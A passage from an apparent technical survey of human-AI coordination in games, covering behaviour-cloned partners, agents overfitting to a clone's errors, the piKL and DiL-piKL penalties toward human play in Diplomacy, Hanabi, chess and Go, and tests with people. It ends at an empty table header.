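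A clone also acts more randomly than a self-play partner, which could explain the gain by itself. The agent may have done better only because it met more situations in training, whether or not the clone resembled people. The researchers thought this unlikely, arguing that the population agent should also have been more robust and that a planner can handle any situation, yet both did badly. A population of three is a weak test of robustness. The planner is better evidence, because its assumptions about its partner caused its failure.

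Later evidence makes the alternative more plausible. Gessler and colleagues recovered much of the cross-play loss in these kitchens just by varying the starting positions. They also tested the published agents, including the human-aware ones, and found that in Cramped Room the agents stopped making progress when a person put plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down. So the human model probably helped both by giving the agent realistic expectations and by exposing it to more situations in the kitchen. Training with a partner that was just as erratic but unlike people would have separated the two effects.

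### Exploiting an imperfect model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to do whatever scores well with its training partner. If that partner is a clone, meaning a model trained to imitate human play, the agent can benefit from the clone's errors as much as from its skills. It exploits those errors when it learns actions that the clone responds to well but people do not.

Training looks for the policy π with the highest J(π, ĥ), the average score with the clone ĥ. The goal is a high J(π, h), the average score with people, where h is the way people play. The score with the clone exceeds the score with people by more for some policies than for others, and training favors the policies with the largest gap.

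Suppose that after a normal hint in Hanabi, people play the right card 85 percent of the time and the clone 80 percent. After an odd hint that people almost never give, the clone happens to play the right card 90 percent of the time, while people would do so 20 percent of the time. Training with the clone will move the agent to the odd hint, which raises the success rate by 10 percentage points with the clone but lowers it by 65 with people. The human records do little to prevent this, because cloning corrects a model's predictions only in recorded situations, and the odd hint hardly ever appears in the records.

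*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports Hanabi scores that fit this pattern. The researchers trained a clone on about 235,000 games from Board Game Arena. Two copies of the clone average 19.72 points. An agent trained as a best response to the clone, with no penalty for unusual play, averages 23.19 with it, which the researchers read as a sign of overfitting. They also built a stronger human model, which averages up to 22.66 with itself. The agent they trained to respond to that model, with a penalty for unusual play, scores 23.34 with it. That is only 0.15 points more than the first agent scores with the clone, although the stronger model scores almost three points more than the clone when each plays with itself.

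A high score with a weak partner does not prove exploitation, because a good player can also help a weak one score well honestly, by giving hints that are hard to misread. Scores with people help to distinguish the two. The unregularized agent averaged 16.73 with 56 people of mixed skill, far below its 23.19 with the clone, but a third of these people were beginners or newcomers, and human experts did no better with them. The agent's results with experts are better evidence. It averaged 21.21 with them, two points lower than with the clone, although experts are stronger players. This is what one would expect if the agent had come to rely on the clone's peculiarities. Differences in conventions may also have contributed, since experts tend to play on other websites than the one that supplied the training games.

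Penalizing the agent for departing from human play, as piKL does, addresses the source of the problem because the penalty applies to the odd hint itself.

### Where clones misrepresent people

A clone can also play worse than the people it copies, as it does in chess, Go and Diplomacy. Hu and colleagues note that it often falls below even their average. One reason is that strong players look several moves ahead, while a clone predicts each action without search. Mistakes also accumulate, because a small error takes the clone into a position that the human players would have avoided, where it has less data to predict from and errs again. An agent trained with such a partner learns to guard against blunders that a real partner would not make, and has little incentive to attempt plays that need a competent partner.

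Hanabi seems to contradict this, since the clone's score of 19.72 is well above the 15.88 that people averaged in its training games. Hu and colleagues explain that the clone always takes its most probable action, which removes people's occasional slips. Its copies also share every convention, while people on a website may not. Stronger players, however, score higher than their clones. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained clones on games from hanab.live, a website whose players use a common set of conventions.

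| | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| People, average score in a released sample | 23.4 | 23.3 |
| Clones with themselves, average score | 19.0–19.6 | 5.2–7.3 |
| Clones' games that scored zero | 11–18% | 66–76% |
| Clones after further training with a penalty for departing from the clone | 22.6–23.0 | 20.9–21.2 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the sample contains no game below 13 points. Still, reinforcement learning brought the clones close to those scores even though a penalty held them near their original habits, which shows that they had already learned a good deal about the game. But the clones lacked the ability to recover when a game went wrong. In the researchers' tests, teams that included clones mostly either did very well or lost all their lives.

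A clone's responses to unfamiliar play are also arbitrary. If an agent blocks a doorway for fifty steps, the network still outputs a probability for each action, but nothing in the human records determines those probabilities. Hu and colleagues warn that an agent may build strategies on these responses, and that such strategies can confuse people or even make them quit because their partner seems to make no sense.

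Clones can also miss much of the variety among people. Yu and colleagues measured what share of the onions and deliveries each player handled in games played by Carroll's clones and in the human games. The clones' games covered only a narrow part of the human range.

But even a very bad clone can be a useful training partner. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player games and tested what agents could learn from them, using the further-trained clones as human proxies. A clone trained on the released games averaged 2.12 points with the proxies, but an agent trained as a best response to such a clone averaged 19.41. Self-play without human data averaged 10.16. Off-belief learning, which also uses no human data, did best with 21.04, so a small set of human games was less useful here than a good zero-shot method.

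### Observationally augmented self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed an early remedy in the same paper as their experiment with left- and right-hand traffic. Their method, observationally augmented self-play, does without a cloned partner. The agent trains with copies of itself, but it also learns to predict a small number of recorded actions from the group it will join. Roughly, it maximizes

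J(π, π) + c × Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded situations s and the actions a that group members took in them, and c sets how much the records count.

Left-hand and right-hand driving earn the same score in self-play, so a few records of cars that keep right can determine which one the agent learns. The agent then learns from self-play whatever the records don't show, such as how to avoid a collision at a crossing, while still keeping right. Similarly, if each of three landmarks has its own symbol, one record per landmark is enough to identify which of the 6,840 possible codes is in use. Cloning alone would need examples of nearly everything. Combining records with self-play also avoids two of the problems with cloned partners, because the agent gets its skill from the game's score and has no fixed partner to exploit.

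The method assumes that the group already plays an equilibrium, which the agent only has to join. Carroll and colleagues object that people make mistakes and may not be playing any equilibrium. An agent that practices with copies of itself still expects a partner as capable as itself, which is why the self-play agents in Overcooked waited beside the wrong pot. Hu and colleagues add that the method may not capture partners of very different skill when the records come from many players. It suits a community with one settled convention better than the users of a large gaming website.

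### Testing agents on human proxies

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers still regularly use proxies for them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports scores with proxies, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports both scores with proxies and tests with 40 people.

The proxy used in the test is often built in much the same way as the agent's training partner. In Carroll's study the two clones learned from different games, but they had the same network design, features, rule for getting unstuck and population of players. Using separate games protects against errors that come from a small sample, but not against errors that every clone of this kind makes. If both clones respond to an odd action in the same way and people would respond differently, an agent that learned to exploit the clones'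 response in training will also score higher for it in the test.

Dizdarević and colleagues guard against part of this problem by keeping their proxies on a server and allowing each entrant a single run of 1,000 games. They also checked that the two-player proxies play like people. The proxies predict 63 percent of the actions in unseen human games, slightly less than the clones they started from, and give hints about as often as people do. But these checks cover only play among people or among the proxies, and a proxy could pass them and still respond strangely to an unfamiliar agent. When the researchers trained a best response to a clone of the full dataset, from which the proxies also came, it scored 22.59 with the proxies, almost as much as they score with themselves. The same method had scored 19.41 with the small released dataset. The additional data surely helped, but the common origin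 may have helped too, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed. The researchers say that ultimately validating the proxies requires games with people.

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, tested whether agents score higher with new simulated partners when those partners are built the same way as their training partners. In their task, two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play averaged 280 points with new partners built by the same procedure as their training partners, and 233 with partners built in three other ways. For agents from population-based training, the averages were 278 and 243. One of the three other procedures produced partners that were hard for every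 agent to play with, and excluding them shrinks the drops to roughly 20 and 10 points. None of the partners in the study imitated people, so the effect could be larger or smaller with partners that do.

Yu and colleagues tested the same four training methods with Carroll's clones and with human volunteers, 12 per kitchen, so their scores allow a direct comparison between proxies and people. All four methods vary the agent's training partners and use no human data, so none of the agents had trained with a clone. The figures below average the two starting positions.

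| Kitchen | Partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Population entropy | Trajectory diversity | Hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Clone | 243 | 248 | 242 | 259 |
| | People | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | Clone | 161 | 163 | 146 | 160 |
| | People | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | Clone | 94 | 110 | 57 | 107 |
| | People | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |

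Tests with the clones correctly identified the weakest method in all three kitchens, though with people it was barely behind in two of them. The tests were much less reliable at identifying the best method. In Counter Circuit, population entropy and hidden preferences scored about the same with the clones, but people scored 21 points more with the hidden-preference agents, about one extra soup per round. People and these agents passed onions across the middle counter more often than other teams did. In Asymmetric Advantages, hidden preferences led by at least 11 points with the clones, but people did equally well with every method. Yu and colleagues think the teams there had reached the highest possible score.

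People also scored higher than the clones with every method. That comparison is less controlled, because the volunteers had a warm-up period and the researchers slowed the agents to human speed. Two of the published figures for Asymmetric Advantages are identical, including their standard deviations, which may be a copying error.

Results from three kitchens and four methods are limited evidence. Simmons and colleagues write that researchers rarely test directly how well rankings with simulated partners predict results with people. They plan to have 100 people play with each of their four kinds of agent and compare the resulting ranking with the one from simulation.

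## The KL penalty toward human play: how piKL works

A penalty for departing from human play can keep an agent from exploiting a clone's errors. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) built the piKL planning methods around such a penalty in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, aiming for programs that play about as well as human experts and still choose moves a person might choose. The methods apply the penalty while a program plans its next move, so they can improve on a clone without training a new policy.

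The clone is the anchor policy and stays fixed. The agent may depart from it, but incurs a penalty scaled by the anchor strength λ.

### The objective and its solution

Write π(a) for the probability that the agent takes action a, τ(a) for the anchor policy's probability, and Q(a) for the expected score after that action. piKL looks for the policy that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ),

where the sum runs over all actions and KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)) is the KL divergence from the anchor policy. λ is the price, in points, of departing by one nat.

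Suppose for now that the other players' policies are fixed, so that every Q(a) is a fixed number. The best policy is then

π\*(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the value, which gives Q(a) = λ ln(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

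λ ln Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The agent's choice doesn't affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the agent does best by playing π\*.

It helps to compare two actions, a and b:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) × exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ).

If people take action *a* 1,000 times less often than action *b*, the agent takes both equally often when *a* is worth λ × ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9λ more. If people take *a* a million times less often than *b*, the required advantage only doubles, to 13.8λ, so it rises slowly as an action gets rarer.

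As λ grows, the exponential factor approaches 1 for every action, and the agent's policy approaches the anchor policy. As λ shrinks toward zero, the agent approaches a best response, choosing the highest-scoring action among those the anchor might play. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling both λ and the scores leaves the policy unchanged. Jacob and colleagues used values around 0.1 and below in Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, and up to 50 in Hanabi, where their estimates can run from −25 to 25.

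### Attacking an ally at three values of λ

Suppose that in a certain Diplomacy position, people keep an alliance 70 percent of the time, hold their units in place 28 percent of the time and attack their ally 2 percent of the time. Keeping the alliance is worth 0, holding 0.1 and attacking 0.5.

At λ = 0.1, the three weights are 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.70, 0.28 × e¹ ≈ 0.76 and 0.02 × e⁵ ≈ 2.97. They add up to 4.43, so the agent attacks with probability 2.97/4.43 ≈ 67 percent. The same calculation gives the other rows.

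| λ | Keep | Hold | Attack | KL from the anchor (nats) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% | 5% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 17% | 67% | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% | 3.91 | 0.50 |

The change is abrupt because λ sits inside an exponential. Attacking and keeping the alliance are equally likely at λ ≈ 0.14, but a small change in λ in either direction makes one clearly more likely than the other. At λ = 0.1, the mixture in the table is worth 0.35 − 0.1 × 2.03 ≈ 0.15 after the penalty. Always attacking would be worth 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.91 ≈ 0.11, and copying people would be worth 0.04.

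### Updating all players together

The ally in this example does nothing, but a real ally might see the attack coming. To account for that, Jacob and colleagues extended hedge, an older algorithm for approximating equilibria, into piKL-hedge. In Diplomacy, the program runs it afresh every turn:

1. For each player, draw up to 30 likely actions from the policy learned from human games. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates every player's score after any combination of these actions.
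2. Give each player a policy in which the probability of action a is proportional to exp((Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)). Here Q(a) is the action's average score so far, and κ is a temperature that falls from round to round.
3. Draw one action for each player from these policies.
4. For each player, work out what every one of its actions would have scored against the actions just drawn for the others. Add the results to the averages Q(a) and return to step 2.

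After 512 rounds, the agent plays the average of its policies from all rounds. The temperature κ keeps the early policies from reacting too strongly to a few samples. As κ approaches zero, the formula in step 2 becomes τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), the solution for fixed opponents, except that each player's values depend on what the others have learned to do.

To continue the example, suppose the ally can either guard the border or leave it open, and people guard it 20 percent of the time. An attack is worth 0.6 against an open border and 0.1 against a guarded one, which averages to the earlier 0.5. For the ally, guarding is worth 0, and leaving the border open is worth 0.1 if the agent doesn't attack and −0.5 if it does. With λ = 0.1 for both players, a 67 percent chance of attack makes the ally guard much more often, which lowers the value of attacking. The loop settles with the agent attacking 37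 percent of the time and the ally guarding 45 percent.

The penalty also affects which convention the players settle on. In the earlier example, two drivers score +1 on the same side and −1 on different sides. If the anchor policy keeps right 90 percent of the time, the only equilibrium at λ = 0.5 has both drivers nearly always keeping right. At λ = 0.2, there is also an equilibrium in which both nearly always keep left. A driver whose partner keeps left loses two points by keeping right, so right has only 9 × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.0004 times the weight of left. A weak penalty thus doesn't rule out a convention that people rarely use. The loop would probably still reach the human convention, because its early policies lean toward the anchor, so the first averages favor keeping right.

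### What the theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues prove two main results about piKL-hedge. The first concerns regret, which is how much more a player could have scored, after penalties, with the best single policy in hindsight. If R is the total regret after T rounds and D is the range of possible scores, the average policy satisfies

KL(average policy ‖ anchor policy) ≤ (R/T + D)/λ.

With a suitable learning rate, the average regret R/T shrinks to zero, which leaves a limit of D/λ. The proof compares the agent's policy with the anchor. Copying the anchor incurs no penalty, and no policy can outscore it by more than D, so an agent whose penalty exceeded D would have done better to copy it. The result holds for any number of players, whatever the others do.

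The limit is often loose. In the first alliance example, where D = 0.5, it is 1 nat at λ = 0.5 and 5 nats at λ = 0.1, while the actual divergences are 0.02 and 2.03 nats. By the same argument, dividing the agent's actual gain over the anchor by λ gives tighter limits of about 0.04 and 3.1 nats. In Diplomacy, where D = 1, the theorem allows 10 nats at λ = 0.1, so an agent could always take an action that people choose once in 22,000 turns and still be within the limit. At λ = 0.001 the limit is 1,000 nats, which rules out practically nothing, and this matters for how far the penalty can limit manipulative moves.

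The second theorem limits how much the penalty can reduce a player's strength in two-player zero-sum games. For each player, let β be the largest value of ln(1/τ(a)) over all actions, which is large if the anchor makes some action very rare. When both players use piKL-hedge, their average policies approach a pair in which neither could gain more than the larger of the two players' λβ values by switching policies. If the rarest action has a probability of 2 percent under the anchor, this limit is about 0.39 points at λ = 0.1 and 0.004 at λ = 0.001. Jacob and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players distribute coins over several fields and try to win the most fields. As they raised λ, the policy moved closer to the anchor and became easier to exploit.

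Bakhtin and colleagues later improved the theory with a regret bound that no longer depends on a carefully chosen learning rate. They also show that in two-player zero-sum games the policies themselves, not only their averages, converge to the single equilibrium of the game with penalties. These results don't guarantee strong play in seven-player Diplomacy, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

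### Human error and tree search

Economists had a similar formula before piKL. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players make mistakes, but the more a mistake lowers their payoff, the less often they make it. piKL-hedge approaches such an equilibrium if the anchor gives every action the same probability, because τ(a) then cancels out and only exp(Q(a)/λ) remains. In the first alliance example at λ = 0.5, a player with this uniform anchor would attack 55 percent of the time. With the human anchor, the player attacks only 5 percent of the time, because the probability then depends on how rarely people attack allies as well as on what the attack is worth.

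Standard tree search has a similar penalty built in. Programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, choose a move by simulating many continuations. In each simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1),

where N counts all simulations so far, n(a) counts those that tried move a, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search toward moves that τ favors until the search has tried them often enough. Jacob and colleagues draw on a 2020 result by Grill and colleagues, who showed that the resulting move frequencies approximately maximize expected score minus a KL penalty with λ ≈ c/√N. If τ comes from human games, ordinary tree search already penalizes departures from human play.

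The two penalties measure the divergence in opposite directions. piKL-hedge uses KL(π ‖ τ), which becomes infinite if the agent takes an action the anchor never takes. Tree search corresponds to KL(τ ‖ π), which becomes infinite if the agent never takes an action the anchor sometimes takes. With this second penalty, the best policy is λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the alliance example, this policy attacks 12 percent of the time at λ = 0.5, compared with 5 percent for piKL-hedge. At λ = 0.02 it attacks 96 percent of the time, so the agent still occasionally keeps the alliance or holds. Jacob and colleagues write that the exact form of the penalty did not matter much in their applications.

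### Chess and Go

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used the Maia models, clones that other researchers trained on about 10 million online games for each of several skill levels. For Go, they trained a clone on about 73,000 professional games. They added a tree search with 50 simulations per move and varied c. In the table, accuracy is the share of human moves that the program ranked first. The chess columns are for players rated 1900 to 1999. The scores come from 1,000 games per setting against the clone without search, with a draw counting as half a win.

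| c | Chess accuracy | Chess score against the clone | Go accuracy | Go score against the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

Most of these settings improved both strength and accuracy at predicting human moves, and accuracy fell below the clone's only at the weakest penalty. The accuracy gains are small but much larger than the standard errors of about 0.1 points.

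Adding a little planning probably makes a clone more human because people plan ahead and clones do not. Two other results fit this explanation. Search raised accuracy by only 0.2 points for chess players rated around 1100, who presumably plan less deeply than stronger players. For 1900-rated players, it raised accuracy by 0.8 points in three-minute games but by about 2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and extra time for each move. Search also improved the predicted probabilities of human moves, not just the top choice.

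Strong play alone does not explain why search with a human prior resembles human play. KataGo, a Go program that learns by self-play, matched only 35 to 43 percent of the professionals' moves, although its stronger versions play better than any human. Jacob and colleagues didn't test their programs against people, so the scores measure only the improvement over the clone.

### Diplomacy

The Diplomacy tests used piKL-hedge, with a policy learned from human games as the anchor. Jacob and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of the anchor policy. They also tested each agent in a mixed pool, drawing all seven players at random from eight programs, some of which imitate people and some of which search for equilibria. If all seven players were equally strong, each would again average 14.3 percent.

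| Agent | Score among six anchor policies | Score in the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| Plain hedge (no penalty) | 46.5% | 31.7% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted the orders in 226 unseen human games as accurately as the anchor policy did, and Jacob and colleagues reported that it scored 1.4 times as high. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting of λ clearly predicted people better than the anchor did. At λ = 0.001, the agent predicted people less well than the anchor but about 6 percent better than search without a penalty. Self-play agents did worst, and DORA, which learned without human games, predicted only 29 percent of orders.

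A mild penalty also raised the score among the anchor policies. The penalty applies to all seven players in the loop, so it changes the agent's predictions of how the others will act as well as restricting its own choices. Plain hedge assumes opponents who play an equilibrium, but these opponents imitate people. The test favors piKL, because the six opponents use the same policy as its anchor. In the mixed pool, piKL's lead over plain hedge is only 1.2 points, with standard errors of about 0.7 on each score, and could be chance. The most human-like setting barely beat an equal share in that pool, so accurate imitation still sacrifices a lot of strength against good opponents.

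### Hanabi

In Hanabi, the program can apply the closed formula directly. Jacob and colleagues started from a search method called SPARTA. For each legal action, it simulates the rest of the game for different possible hands, with both players following the clone, and averages the final scores to get Q(a). Their version then chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

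The clone predicted 63.6 percent of human actions, and SPARTA without a penalty predicted 25.3 percent. At λ = 10, the new method was as accurate as the clone, and two copies of it averaged 21.98 points, compared with the clone's 19.72. The improvement came largely from avoiding blunders that lose all three lives. Such a blunder can lower the score by 15 points or more, which is enough to reduce an action's weight by a factor of at least e¹·⁵ ≈ 4.5 even at λ = 10. When actions are worth about the same, the agent's choices stay close to human habits.

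The penalty also helped when both players searched. SPARTA assumes that the partner follows the clone, which is no longer true if the partner searches too. Without a penalty, the average score fell from 22.78 with one searching player to 19.98 with two. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, it rose from 23.07 to 23.72, because each player stayed close enough to the clone for the other's assumption to remain useful. These games were between programs, so the scores don't measure how well the agents play with people.

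### Other forms of the penalty

Later work applies the penalty during training and to other tasks. Cornelisse and colleagues train driving agents with the penalty in the direction KL(τ ‖ π), averaged over the situations that come up during self-play. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary self-play. Lerer and Peysakhovich's earlier method matched human actions only in recorded situations. Applying the penalty in the situations the agent reaches covers more of its behavior, but when those situations are unlike the clone's training data, the clone's predictions are arbitrary and pull the agent toward behavior that isn't human. The penalty probably makes this less common by keeping the agent near situations similar to the training data.

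*AssistanceZero* (2025) uses piKL to model people while training assistants for them in a building game. The model is a tree search guided by a clone, and it assigns zero probability to moves the search never tried. If a person makes one such move, the usual measure of prediction error becomes infinite, so the researchers calculate the policy that the search would reach after infinitely many simulations, which gives every action some probability. When planning, this human model assumes that the other agent does nothing, so the two agents' policies don't adjust to each other as they do in piKL-hedge.

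Recent papers study the same objective in wider classes of games. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) considers games in which a single shared function roughly captures every player's incentives, and penalizes each player for departing from its own reference policy. In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026), players learn from recorded data and the penalty applies at every step, so the value of a position includes future penalties. In piKL-hedge, the penalty covers only the current turn, and the estimated scores do not include penalties from later turns.

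λ can also vary with the situation. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) plans the paths of several moving agents and adjusts the balance between the task and recorded behavior according to the current state. It also shows that the game with penalties has an equilibrium if linear approximations can describe the motion and the costs.

### DiL-piKL: a range of λ for others, a low λ for oneself

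With a single λ, piKL models all players as equally human-like. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced that λ with a probability distribution in a method called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In every round of the loop, the program draws a λ for each player and uses it in the update formula. Each λ can stand for a type of player. Players with a high λ follow human habits even when this loses them points, while players with a low λ mostly take the best action available.

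The mixture gives serious mistakes a higher probability than a comparable single λ does. Real opponents do make such mistakes, especially when their skill varies. Suppose people choose two moves equally often, but one is worth 0.05 less. If λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the worse move has a predicted probability of about 10 percent. A single λ of about 0.022 would give the same forecast. If the difference is 0.2, the mixture still gives the worse move a 3 percent chance, while the single λ gives it a chance of about 1 in 8,000.

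In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues used these four values with equal probability to forecast how all seven players would act, but the agent chose its own action with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn, it used a higher range for the forecasts and 0.01 for itself, to make its openings more varied and more like people's.

The main design choice in DiL-piKL is to use higher values of λ for forecasting the other players' moves than for choosing the agent's own. If both are very high, the agent imitates the clone. If both are close to zero, it looks for an equilibrium without regard to human habits. If λ is high for the others and zero for the agent, it plays a best response to the clone. Bakhtin and colleagues chose a point between these extremes because an agent that cooperates with people should respond well to their behavior, including their mistakes, but need not copy those mistakes. The other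 players don't know that the agent's λ is unusually low, so the forecasts treat it as an ordinary member of the population.

At λ = 0.0001, the penalty hardly restricts the agent's own choice. If people take one action a million times less often than another, the agent is equally likely to choose either when the rarer one raises the expected score by 0.0014, or about a seventh of a percentage point. The human anchor therefore affects the agent's forecasts of others more than its own moves, but it still affects those moves indirectly. Support works only if the neighbor moves as expected, so realistic forecasts favor plans that fit human habits. The agent also considers only about 30 actions per turn, drawn from a network whose training includes human-like play.

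A low λ gives less protection than a high one against exploiting a flawed human model. If the forecast wrongly predicts that people will respond well to an odd move, a low λ won't stop the agent from making it. Bakhtin and colleagues rely on better forecasts instead. The mixture predicts fewer very bad moves than a plain clone does, and they argue that this reduces overfitting to the clone's errors.

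With networks trained only on human games, DiL-piKL did only slightly better than plain hedge against a varied population of programs. It helped much more when the networks had also been trained through self-play that used DiL-piKL. That training starts from the human-trained networks and follows DORA's procedure, but it computes each turn's policies with DiL-piKL and keeps the anchor fixed. The program chooses moves in its training games with a randomly drawn λ, so the training data includes positions from both human-like and stronger play. Bakhtin and colleagues trained their agent Diplodocus this way and then tested it with people.

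## Tests of human-regularized agents with people in Diplomacy and Hanabi

### Diplodocus

Self-play changed both of Diplodocus's networks, but the anchor policy, a clone of human play, stayed fixed. On every turn of every training game, DiL-piKL penalized all seven players for departing from that clone, so an unusual habit could persist only if its benefit outweighed the penalty each time it came up.

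Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that began with networks trained on human games but had no anchor. It was worse at predicting human moves and much weaker against six copies of a human-like search program.

The researchers trained two versions of Diplodocus. Players in the training games had a λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low, and 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High. In the tests, both versions chose their own moves with λ = 0.0001 after the first turn, which hardly restricts them. The test results are therefore evidence about training an agent among human-like players and having it predict what people will do, but only weak evidence about keeping its own moves close to human ones.

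For comparison, the researchers trained BRBot, a best response to the clone. Its training was the same except that one player in each game had no penalty and the other six only imitated people. The last entrant was DORA, which had learned without data from human games.

Each of these four agents played 50 tournament games, always with six people who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The 62 people ranged from beginners to experts. They earned an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to collude. Each game ended at a random point, so nobody could plan for the last turn.

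| Player | Games | Average score (equal play: 14.3%) | Elo rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 162 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games and follow the Elo rating, which also accounts for the strength of the opponents and the starting position. The ± figures are standard errors. Diplodocus-High's 4-point lead over BRBot has a standard error of about √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not clearly show a difference between Diplodocus and BRBot, or prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80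 or so before the intended end dates, which the agents had trained for.

The 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three times its standard error. Even BRBot scored 10 points more than DORA, so most of the advantage probably comes from using human games at all. The tournament results don't show how much the penalty adds.

Tests among programs do show a difference between Diplodocus and BRBot. In a mixed pool, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 percent and BRBot scored 18 percent, with standard errors of about 1 point. But five of the eight other programs in the pool also planned with DiL-piKL, which may have favored Diplodocus.

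### What the experts thought

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to judge the four agents without knowing which was which. Each expert reviewed seven tournament games per agent, one for each starting country, and no two experts saw the same games.

| | Strongest | Most human-like | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
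| Expert 2 | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High |
| Expert 3 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low |

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus every time, but they disagreed about the two versions. Expert 1 called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while Expert 2 called it very weak. Expert 1 would least like to work with Diplodocus-High, which seemed "very much in it for itself", but Expert 2 praised it for sparing weak allies it could easily have attacked. With only seven games, the experts may have seen the agents at their best or worst.

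The experts agreed more about the other two agents, DORA and BRBot. All three found DORA weak. Expert 1 thought it misjudged what people would do, and Expert 3 noted that it attacked too many players at once without allowing for their anger. BRBot's tactics got mixed reviews, but all three experts criticized how it cooperated. It kept offering support that made no sense, sometimes to every neighbor at once, which Expert 1 found a little duplicitous. An agent that had learned to exploit a clone might behave like this, because a clone may respond well to offers that a person would find suspicious. The experts' comments therefore give some support to the penalty, which the scores do not, but the comments come from only three people.

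Expert 1 also noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and sometimes undid its own efforts to win a partner over. This fits how the agent plans, since it solves each turn afresh and its penalty for departing from human play is too weak to make it keep alliances as people usually do.

### The three steps of piKL3

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues compared piKL3, a human-regularized agent, with an unregularized best response to a clone. Each of piKL3's three steps addresses a weakness of that simpler method.

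The first step is to build human models that play better than the clone. The researchers had the program play 250,000 games in which both players searched ahead and were penalized for departing from the clone. They drew each player's λ from a range around 1, 2, 5 or 10. Lower values give stronger and less human-like play. They then trained a new network to imitate these games. It takes the level of λ as an input, so it can act as partners of different skill. Even at the highest level of λ, the network averages 21.81 points when paired with itself, about two more than the clone.

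The second step trains a best response to this network, with a new partner level in each game. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ ln τ(a),

where Q(a) is the expected score after action a, τ is the original clone and λ is 0.1. At this λ, an action that people take 1,000 times less often than another must be worth about 0.69 points more. The odd hint in the earlier example, which raised the clone's success rate on one card by 10 percentage points, would probably not be worth that much.

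The third step adds search during actual play to catch the worst mistakes when people create unfamiliar situations. This search has its own penalty (λ = 2) for departing from the second step's policy, rather than from the clone, so it changes that policy's choice only when the simulated scores differ a lot.

### Hanabi with strangers

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers from places such as Reddit, Facebook and Hanabi chat groups. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with the unregularized best response and one with a human expert, in random order. Each expert had played for more than 500 hours. All players had random usernames, and the programs varied how long they waited before moving, so that testers could not easily tell who was human.

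| Testers | With a human expert | With the unregularized agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
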